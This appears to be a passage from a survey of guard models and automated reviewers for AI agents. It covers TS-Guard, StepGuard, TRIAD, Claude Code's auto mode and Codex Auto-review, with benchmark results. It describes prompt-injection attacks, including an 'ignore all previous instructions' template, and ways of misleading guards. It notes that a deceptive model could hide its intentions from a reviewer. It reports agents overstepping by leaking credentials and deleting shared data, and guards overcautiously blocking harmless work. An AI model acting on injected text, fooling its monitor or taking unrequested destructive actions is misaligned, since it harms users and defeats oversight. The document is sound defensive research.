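Of these steps, 673 came from AgentAlign. Its answers to harmful requests are refusals, which contain no misbehaviour to learn from, so the researchers had GPT-4o act on the requests and recorded what it did. The other 1,520 came from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which simulates agents in ten fields such as finance and medicine and includes 400 tools for attackers to exploit. Each step has three labels: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an injection, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

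TS-Guard writes a short analysis and then predicts all three labels. Reinforcement learning scores the prediction as

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}[\hat{h} \neq h] - \tfrac{1}{3}[\hat{v} \neq v] - \tfrac{1}{3}[\hat{y} \neq y].$$

Here $h$, $v$ and $y$ are the correct labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. A hat marks the guard's prediction, and each bracket equals 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the email assistant proposes to open passwords.txt. A guard that judges the request harmless and the call unsafe, but misses the link to the stranger's email, earns 2/3.

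The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each example and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Because the score covers all three labels, training can favour an answer that identifies the cause of the danger over one that merely guesses "unsafe". When the researchers rewarded a guard for the safety label alone, it performed worse and raised more false alarms.

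TS-Guard caught 89% of the unsafe calls from AgentDojo. GPT-4o, instructed to do the same job, caught all of them, but the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 62% of the safe calls, compared with about 7% for TS-Guard. According to the paper that reports these results, many guards respond to an injection anywhere in the history by flagging the agent's next call, even when that call is harmless. TS-Guard's 89% counts its middle verdict, "controversial", as a detection. The rate falls to 53% if only "unsafe" counts.

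Other researchers have built guards that are themselves agents and work through a checklist before giving a verdict. One of these, AGrail, adapts its checks as it goes. *ToolSafe* compares AGrail with TS-Guard using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. AGrail, running on GPT-4o, scored 85.8 on AgentHarm's calls and 58.1 on AgentDojo's, while TS-Guard scored 90.2 and 86.2. *ToolSafe* also reports that an AGrail check takes about 8 times as long as a TS-Guard check, although the times it lists, 8.75 and 1.36 seconds, give a ratio of 6.4. An agent making ten tool calls would spend almost a minute and a half waiting for AGrail.

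### StepGuard: matched examples and balanced training

Real examples of unsafe actions are scarce, and a guard that learns from too few may pick up a shortcut, such as treating every bank transfer as dangerous. Zheng and colleagues built StepGen, a program that uses language models to write training examples in groups. For the email assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. StepGen picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm and 8 to 15 tools. A language model writes a task around them and marks one action in the plan as the first unsafe one.
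2. Language models act out the plan with simulated tool results. The agent reads the inbox, meets the stranger's line and opens passwords.txt.
3. StepGen keeps everything before the unsafe action and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses. In the other, it points out the attack and finishes the summary.
4. A language model writes a separate harmless session with the same tools, in which, say, the user asks to open a file of their own.
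5. A model labels each action safe or unsafe and explains why. Fixed rules and a further model check then discard faulty groups. In one batch on prompt injection, 1,630 of 5,250 groups survived.

The unsafe session and its two safe continuations share the same history, including the attack, so a guard has to look at what the agent does next to tell them apart. The harmless session counters the shortcut of judging a call by which tool it uses.

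Zheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 of these examples, with explanations written by GPT-5.4. The trained model was overcautious, judging 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. They then used another 4,000 examples for reinforcement learning with Balance-GRPO.

An answer earns 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also names the right category of risk. As in ordinary GRPO, the software samples several answers to each example, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, which gives each answer an advantage $A$. Balance-GRPO multiplies this by two weights:

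$$A' = c\,\omega A.$$

The weight $c$ is larger for whichever class, safe or unsafe, has fewer examples in the batch. The weight $\omega$ depends on the gap $\Delta$, which is the guard's current accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones. Leaving aside some limits and a small tolerance, and taking equal accuracy as the target,

$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + 2\max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + 2\max(\Delta, 0).$$

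If the guard is right on 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones, $\Delta$ is −0.2. Safe examples then have a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones a weight of 1, so training focuses more on reducing false alarms. As the gap closes, the weight on safe examples falls back to 1.

Training the guard with Balance-GRPO instead of ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy on safe cases from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered its accuracy on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The change had a larger effect when the guard was protecting an agent on AgentDojo, where utility rose from 85.3% to 90.7% while attack success rose by only 0.3 points.

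The finished guard averages 83.0% accuracy on three sets of whole trajectories and 84.8% on two sets of single steps, close to GPT-5.4 in the same role. The next table shows how it affected an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B. AgentDyn tests prompt injection in longer tasks, some of which include third-party instructions that the agent should follow. ShieldAgent-THU is an earlier guard for agents. The harm column gives AgentHarm's score for how much of the harmful tasks the agent completed, and the last column covers harmless versions of the same tasks.

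| Guard | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentHarm harm | AgentHarm harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 18.1% | 85.3% | 20.0% | 70.0% | 1.3 | 18.7% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% | 5.4 | 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% | 3.4 | 52.8% |

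Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard cut mean attack success by 77.3% across AgentDojo and AgentDyn and lowered mean utility by 2.8 points, but the two results differed considerably. On AgentDojo, StepGuard stopped about 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and utility rose slightly. On AgentDyn, it stopped 56%, and utility fell by 6.6 points. On AgentHarm, the agent could no longer do about a quarter of the harmless work it had been able to do before, and Zheng and colleagues concede that no method they tested achieved a good balance there.

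The paper also reports results on the two injection benchmarks for Meta-SecAlign, the 70-billion-parameter model with its defence trained in. Attack success was similar to StepGuard's (1.9% and 9.0%), but utility was lower, at 84.5% and 55.0%. This seems to favour the guard, though some of the difference in utility probably comes from Meta-SecAlign being built on an older Llama model.

### Blocking an action or correcting it

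LlamaFirewall ends the session when it detects an attack, so anyone who can email the assistant an attack can stop it from working. *ToolSafe* instead proposes blocking the tool call, adding the guard's analysis to the agent's context and letting the agent try again.

The researchers ran TS-Guard both ways with GPT-4o as the agent. Without a guard, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 56.2% of the time and the agent completed 26.9% of its tasks. Ending the session reduced attack success to 1.0% and completed tasks to 20.8%. Feedback kept attack success nearly as low, at 1.2%, and the agent completed 42.8% of its tasks, about twice as many as when the session was ended.

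The content of the guard's feedback also matters. On ASB, with a smaller Qwen model as the agent, injections succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26.0% when the guard sent back only its safety label, and 7.0% when it sent back its full analysis.

Simple rules can sometimes make corrections without a model. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) places such rules at the same point, where they can pass a call, block it or return a message, such as a notice that the user ID is missing. These rules are better suited to honest mistakes than to attacks.

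Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* that a verdict of "unsafe" covers two situations that call for opposite responses. An agent should refuse a request for a forged passport, but if a user asks for a summary of an inbox that contains an attack, the agent should ignore the attack and write the summary. The guard in their system, TRIAD, therefore gives one of three verdicts: proceed, update or refuse.

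They trained this guard, Tri-Guard, from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on recorded agent sessions. They labeled harmless sessions "proceed", sessions in which an injection had succeeded "update", and sessions with a harmful request "refuse". GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each example, and the researchers discarded any example where its verdict disagreed with the label. In use, when Tri-Guard outputs "update", it sends its explanation to the agent, which proposes a new plan for the guard to check. This can happen up to three times, but 93% of updates needed only one revision.

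The table gives results on ASB with injections in the tool results. Each cell shows attack success first and completed tasks second.

| Agent | No guard | TS-Guard with its own feedback | TS-Guard in TRIAD | Tri-Guard in TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 10.2% / 16.0% | 4.2% / 0.6% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 2.9% / 10.1% | 4.4% / 30.6% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.7% / 10.2% | 4.0% / 13.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
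| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | not reported | 3.5% / 52.3% | 11.4% / 72.8% |

An evaluation that reported only attack success would rank TS-Guard in TRIAD above Tri-Guard with every agent. But with TS-Guard, Qwen3-32B refused 95% of the time and completed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that such guards suppress attacks "largely by blocking or discouraging execution".

Other tests of TS-Guard did not produce near-zero figures, however. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, an agent with TS-Guard completed 92.8% of AgentDojo tasks, slightly more than it did with no guard. In ToolSafe's own runs on ASB, agents with TS-Guard completed 49% and 58% of tasks under this kind of attack. Sun and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, used other agents, and put TS-Guard into a system that expects a three-way verdict it was not trained to give. A utility figure thus depends on the guard, the agent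 and the software between them. All three teams were also testing guards of their own.

Correcting the agent's plan also helps little when it is unclear whether the user permits the action. If an agent proposes to delete a credentials file that looks old, revising the plan and refusing the task are both guesses about what the user wants. *SAFETY SENTRY* gives its guard three verdicts, execute, ask and refuse, so asking the user is a separate outcome.

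### Delay, false alarms and a guard that an attacker can fool

The delay a guard model adds depends on its design. StepGuard takes 0.6 seconds per call on its developers' hardware, or about 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task, which is 7% of the total time. TRIAD is much slower because a correction makes the agent plan again. It lengthened the average step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds. Someone watching the agent would notice this delay, but it would hardly matter for a job that runs overnight.

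False alarms are a more serious objection, even for a guard that rarely raises them. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a guard catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it correctly blocks about 8 and wrongly blocks about 40. Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even though the guard is right about more than 99% of all actions. For half the blocks to be correct, the guard could wrongly block only about 0.08% of harmless actions.

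The research guards are far from this. TS-Guard's AgentDojo scores imply a false-positive rate of 7%, which would mean more than 700 wrong blocks in the same 10,000 actions. StepGuard wrongly flagged 12 of 50 safe sessions in a hand-checked set. These tests somewhat exaggerate the problem, since many of their safe examples contain an attack that the agent resisted, and ordinary work is easier to judge. But when Zheng and colleagues reviewed StepGuard's 307 false alarms on its main tests, the largest group, 44%, involved legitimate use of a sensitive tool, so the matched examples had not fully removed the shortcut.

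Supporters can answer that a false alarm does less harm if it leads to a correction, because an agent that receives mistaken advice may lose only a few seconds before carrying on. Sun and colleagues found that TRIAD barely changed performance on ASB's ordinary tasks when there was no attack. The argument is weaker for AgentHarm's harmless tasks, which resemble harmful ones. The four agents refused between 0% and 4% of these without Tri-Guard and between 12.5% and 19% with it.

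Another objection is that guards do well on tests that resemble their training data. TS-Guard learned from three of ASB's fields, and its 95% accuracy on the other seven was its best result. The researchers compared the texts and found no near-duplicates, but examples from one benchmark can share a style of attack without sharing any wording. Zheng and colleagues later tested TS-Guard on ATBench, a set of long agent sessions, where its accuracy was 56.6%. (TS-Guard learned to judge steps, so whole sessions put it at a disadvantage.)

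StepGuard has better evidence on this point. Its developers removed every first-stage training example with a tool very similar to one in the benchmarks, then retrained that stage. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9%, so familiar tools do not explain its scores. On 100 hand-checked sessions from an NVIDIA dataset not used in training, the finished guard was right 82% of the time.

Finally, an attacker can write text to mislead the guard as well as the agent, for instance by planting a note that the user has already approved the transfer. The June 2026 paper *AgentTrust* warns that trained classifiers such as Llama Guard and Prompt Guard perform worse on unfamiliar input and that simple tricks can evade them. Using the guard to correct the agent may add another risk. TRIAD instructs the agent to treat the guard's feedback as authoritative, so an attack that misleads the guard could reach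 the agent as feedback it has been told to trust. StepGuard's software avoids this by sending the agent only a standard prompt to reconsider, without the guard's reasoning, but it gives up the benefit that ToolSafe found in fuller feedback.

Supporters of a separate guard reply that an attacker has to fool two models with one text, and that the guard has a simpler question to answer. How much protection this adds depends on whether the same attacks work on both models, which the published tests barely address. Sun and colleagues used fixed templates, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, and Zheng and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attackers.

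## How two coding agents use a separate reviewer

Two widely used coding agents now have a prompted guard that checks individual tool calls and decides whether they may run. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in March 2026 under the name auto mode, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex a month later. Both work on people's real projects, whereas TS-Guard and StepGuard have mostly run on benchmarks. Nearly all the figures on auto mode and Auto-review come from the companies that sell them.

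### Approval fatigue

Before these guards existed, the user had to approve risky actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. Some no doubt just wanted a different plan, but the gap suggests that users read plans more closely than single commands.

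Many users avoided permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do most of what a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

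OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe "a sizable minority" who allowed any command beginning with "python". They also point out that people approve commands they don't understand, and that a long job can't run overnight if it stops every few minutes for approval of a routine download.

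The companies also have a commercial interest in using a reviewer, since an agent that stops less often gets more done. Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more code changes, although the most enthusiastic users may also be the most likely to turn it on.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which Claude uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another in which it tried to alter the structure of a production database. Because Anthropic had real examples of overeager actions and honest mistakes, it tuned auto mode's guard, which it calls the classifier, to catch them.

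Another case from the log began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and wrote a command to delete all those that matched a pattern. The user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. In the March design, auto mode would deal with this as follows:

1. The agent lists the branches. A scanner checks the output for planted instructions before the agent reads it and finds none.
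2. The agent proposes the deletion. Claude Code checks whether the tool is on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as file searches, or whether the user has a rule allowing the action. Neither applies.
3. Claude Code checks whether the action only edits files inside the project folder. Those edits go ahead without review, because the project's version history lets the user inspect them later. The deletion doesn't qualify, so it goes to the classifier.
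4. The classifier makes a fast first pass. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking and to answer with a single yes or no. It flags the deletion.
5. The same model reads the same input again, but the final instruction now asks for careful reasoning. The request was vague and the deletion is irreversible, so it blocks the command.
6. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent could then ask the user which branches to delete.

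Most actions pass at step 4, so Anthropic's system runs the slower reasoning only on the few that the first pass flags. The second pass can also reuse most of the computation from the first, so it adds less computation than a separate run would.

When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way with one retry. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there was no user to ask, the March version ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which removes one of the limits on an agent that keeps trying.

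The classifier's policy is written in ordinary prose. Under it, the classifier must judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the command looks, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents. The policy also defines what counts as "outside", which by default is everything except the folder the agent is working in and the shared copies of that project. A company can add its own servers and storage to these trusted locations.

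Anthropic has since arranged the rules in four levels. Hard rules, such as the one against sending sensitive data outside, apply even if the user asks for the action. Softer rules cover destructive actions, and listed exceptions or a user who describes the exact action can override them. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "force-push this branch" does. The user can also forbid an action in conversation. "Don't push" stays in force until the user withdraws it, even if the agent decides that the conditions for lifting the ban have been met. The classifier rereads the conversation for each check, so Anthropic warns that the ban can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message.

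Claude Code can also give part of a job to a second agent, which receives the first agent's instructions as though they came from a user. A guard watching only the second agent would treat everything it does as authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said. It then checks each of the second agent's actions and reviews the finished work in case a prompt injection took control of the agent partway through. If it finds a problem in that last review, the first agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

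### What the classifier reads

The March classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed all of the agent's prose and all tool results.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose from the classifier's input because an agent can justify its own mistake in a way that might mislead the classifier. For example, it might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also removed tool results because injections arrive through them. The classifier rarely needs these results, since an upload that the user never asked for looks wrong whatever prompted it.

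This partly addresses the worry that one piece of text could fool both the agent and its guard. An attacker's text has to get past the scanner and then make the agent produce a command that looks reasonable to a model that hasn't read the text. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than getting past either layer alone, though an injected instruction close to the user's request would succeed more easily.

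Anthropic also tried adding the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's account less influence on the decision. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic published no figures for these trials, and the test set was small. Even so, the first result counts against the argument that the agent's own model is the better judge because it has the most context, since some of that context is the agent's own case for going ahead.

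The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Delete commands pose a similar problem when they use a variable in place of a folder's path. If the classifier can't find where the agent set the variable, it can't determine what the command would erase. Auto mode blocks such commands until the agent writes out the full path or the user names it.

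Anthropic has since restored some context to the classifier, which now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. When a command could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Neither addition relies on what the agent says. Claude Code includes these inputs in the review requests it sends, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now carry out the review instead. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

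### What the second pass costs

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third consisted of artificial attempts to steal data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
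|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With the first pass alone, the classifier would wrongly block about one action in 12. The second pass reduces this to one in 250, which is rare enough that people leave the tool running rather than switch it off. But the second pass can only release actions that the first one flagged, so it was bound to let some dangerous ones through. The miss rate on the real overeager actions more than doubled.

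How much worse it got is hard to say from 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to about nine actions. If the classifier missed exactly nine, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p = 9/52$ is the observed miss rate, $n = 52$ is the number of cases, and $z = 1.96$ sets the confidence level. This gives a range from roughly 9% to 30%. A guard that misses one overeager action in 11 could have produced Anthropic's result, and so could one that misses nearly one in three. (The first pass's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

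The same calculation for the data thefts gives a much narrower range, about 4% to 7%, but that range covers only the kinds of theft that Anthropic thought to generate. The set of real actions is also incomplete, because it could not include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully.

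### Auto mode against human reviewers

To measure how many people check permission requests carefully, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

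The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped six more commands and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so people reviewing in this way add almost nothing as a second check.

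Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue made the testers worse, but they missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had much time to tire.

The conditions probably made people look worse than they are. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, so a bad approval couldn't harm them. An engineer looking after a company's live database has more reason to read the command. The comparison also doesn't report how often either side blocked harmless commands. And since the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% is weaker evidence about the ambiguous cases in which overeager agents do damage. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the March version caught 83%.

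Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

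Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, partly because of these studies. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had first announced it as a research preview for Team customers. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic still says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

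### The Apollo Research test

None of the commands in the testers' study was designed to deceive a classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks working with Anthropic to find harder cases. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, with advice on how to stop them.

Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier explicit rules on handling data and more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a project was public and whether it contained unsaved changes. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

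The result on the second set is more convincing, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the first. The extra information also makes up for some of what the classifier lost when Anthropic removed the tool results. But Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier blocking more actions in general. Anthropic also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

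### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer has fewer actions to judge because Codex first confines the agent to a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the agent can by default change most files in the project folder and read most files on the computer, but it has no network access. It needs no approval to work within these limits.

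The agent will eventually need something outside the sandbox, such as a package from the internet. Codex users used to have to approve each request or give the agent full access. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent decides whether to approve each request instead. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, these requests include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, visits to new websites, and calls to outside tools that require approval. The reviewer can approve a particular request, but it can't widen the sandbox.

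Trębacz and colleagues keep the two roles apart for the same reasons as other supporters of guards. They particularly worry that an agent trained to finish its task will treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, running on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, so it differs from the main agent more in its instructions and input than in any special safety training.

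The reviewer differs from auto mode's classifier most in what it reads. It gets a shortened record that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This reviewer could find out where job abc123 came from, which auto mode's classifier can't. But it also reads the agent's own description of what it is doing and text that an attacker may have planted.

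Codex handles refusals much as Claude Code does. The agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to either continue by a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve the refused action for one more attempt. The reviewer sees that approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of decision.

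Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a user. The numbers depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings, but in this snapshot the sandbox handled nearly 93% of the actions without relying on a reviewer model's judgement.

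### OpenAI's tests and warnings

To check that Auto-review would not get in people's way, OpenAI ran it on requests that its own staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This test relies on staff having approved the right things, but Auto-review is meant to replace people who approve too readily, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been requests that staff should have rejected.

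OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases, because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which covered unintended transfers of data, weakened security and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection attacks that aimed to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed with the reviewer. If so, some of the test's labels are too strict. But the 99.3% figure excludes deletions, and losing data is one of the main risks for users of coding agents.

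On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer's catch rate was 96.1%. A session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is an easier standard than stopping the harmful action itself.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, tells users not to treat its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. They also say it doesn't protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. In OpenAI's example of damage inside the sandbox, an agent could alter a tool stored in the project folder, and the user's editor might later run it outside the sandbox. For cases like this, OpenAI relies on the main agent's training.

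### Why the catch rates do not rank the two systems

The table shows the two designs and each company's own results. Auto mode's catch rates are 100% minus its miss rates.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than read-only ones, edits in the project folder and those covered by the user's rules | Requests to leave the sandbox and other calls that need approval |
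| Agent's prose | Removed | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Tool results | Removed, but a separate scanner checks them | Included where relevant |
| Repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user if there is one | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
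| Other dangerous actions caught | 94.3% of synthetic data thefts | 99.3% of three kinds of synthetic injection |
| Other actions refused | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that staff had approved |

Auto-review has the higher catch rate in both rows, but the tests were too different for this to mean much. Each company wrote or collected its own cases and decided what counted as dangerous. Anthropic's overeager actions came from real sessions, where what the user wanted can be unclear even to a person. The danger may be more obvious in a synthetic case. Even if the tests had been identical, 52 cases would be too few to tell the two systems apart, because auto mode's true catch rate could be from about 70% to 91%, a range that includes Auto-review's 90.3%.

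The reviewers also judge different actions. A destructive command that stays inside the Codex sandbox never goes to Auto-review, so it can't count as a miss. In Claude Code, a similar shell command would usually go to the classifier. Neither company's catch rate measures how much harm gets through the whole system, which is what a user wants to know.

A company can also raise its catch rate by blocking more actions. Auto mode's first pass alone caught 93.4% of the overeager actions, more than Auto-review's 90.3%, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Readers can't use the rates in the table's last row to correct for this, because those rates have different denominators. OpenAI's seven refusals were about 1% of the 720 requests its reviewer received but only 0.07% of all 10,000 actions.

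Both products have changed since these tests. Auto mode's classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, where the March version used Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the summer. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs. Auto mode did better against injections, but the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode. A fair comparison of the reviewers would test both on the same recorded actions, with each adjusted to block the same share of harmless ones.

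## The case that neither can be relied on alone

Some engineers and researchers think developers should limit what an agent can do before they shape what it tends to do. Anthropic, which sells agents with both a trained model and a guard, advises other developers to contain the agent before steering the model. Hong and colleagues argue similarly from software engineering that when a single mistake could be disastrous, a company needs to know which actions its agent cannot take, not just how it usually behaves.

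Their argument has four premises:

1. Any model's judgement will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list in advance the inputs on which it will fail.
2. Sometimes nothing in the record shows that an action is harmful, so a better judge would fail as well.
3. Agents act many times and attackers can keep trying, so small failure rates add up.
4. Limits enforced by ordinary software hold whatever a model decides.

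They conclude that such limits should cap the harm, while training and guards make mistakes within those limits less common. Both Anthropic and Hong and colleagues want models' judgement to play some part.

### Judgement without guarantees

Anthropic bases the first premise on models being probabilistic, but the main difficulty is that a model can be wrong on an input nobody tested, even if its developer makes it give the same answer to the same input every time. Hong and colleagues describe trained models and guard models as inductive. They generalise from examples, so nobody can prove what they will do with a new input. By contrast, a programmer can prove that a line of code will refuse to cancel another customer's ticket.

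The best recent results come close to contradicting the premise that neither can be relied on alone. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the browser failed in all 129 test scenarios when Anthropic's extra safeguards were on. Without them, 3.70% of attacks succeeded when the model used extended thinking, according to Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model).

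The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack worked in 129 scenarios. If attacks worked in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in 20. The attacks were also developed by professional testers against the older Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, so the test doesn't show what someone could do after a week of working on Opus 5. In a more general injection test by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder.

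Nobody has shown that a model's failure rate is zero, or that it can't be. For an assistant that sorts newsletters, a rate this low may be acceptable. The premise matters most when a single failure would do serious damage.

### When the record doesn't show the harm

In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent a colleague's cloud access keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. This is the clearest case of harm that a model could not have recognised from the user's intent. The researcher's email asked whether the colleague could run something, which looked like ordinary teamwork. The attached prompt read like routine task instructions, and it also told the agent to encode the keys before sending them.

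Training the model to rank instructions by source could not have helped, because the instruction came from the user. A guard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have detected no mismatch. Anthropic concludes there was "nothing anomalous for a classifier to catch", and adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

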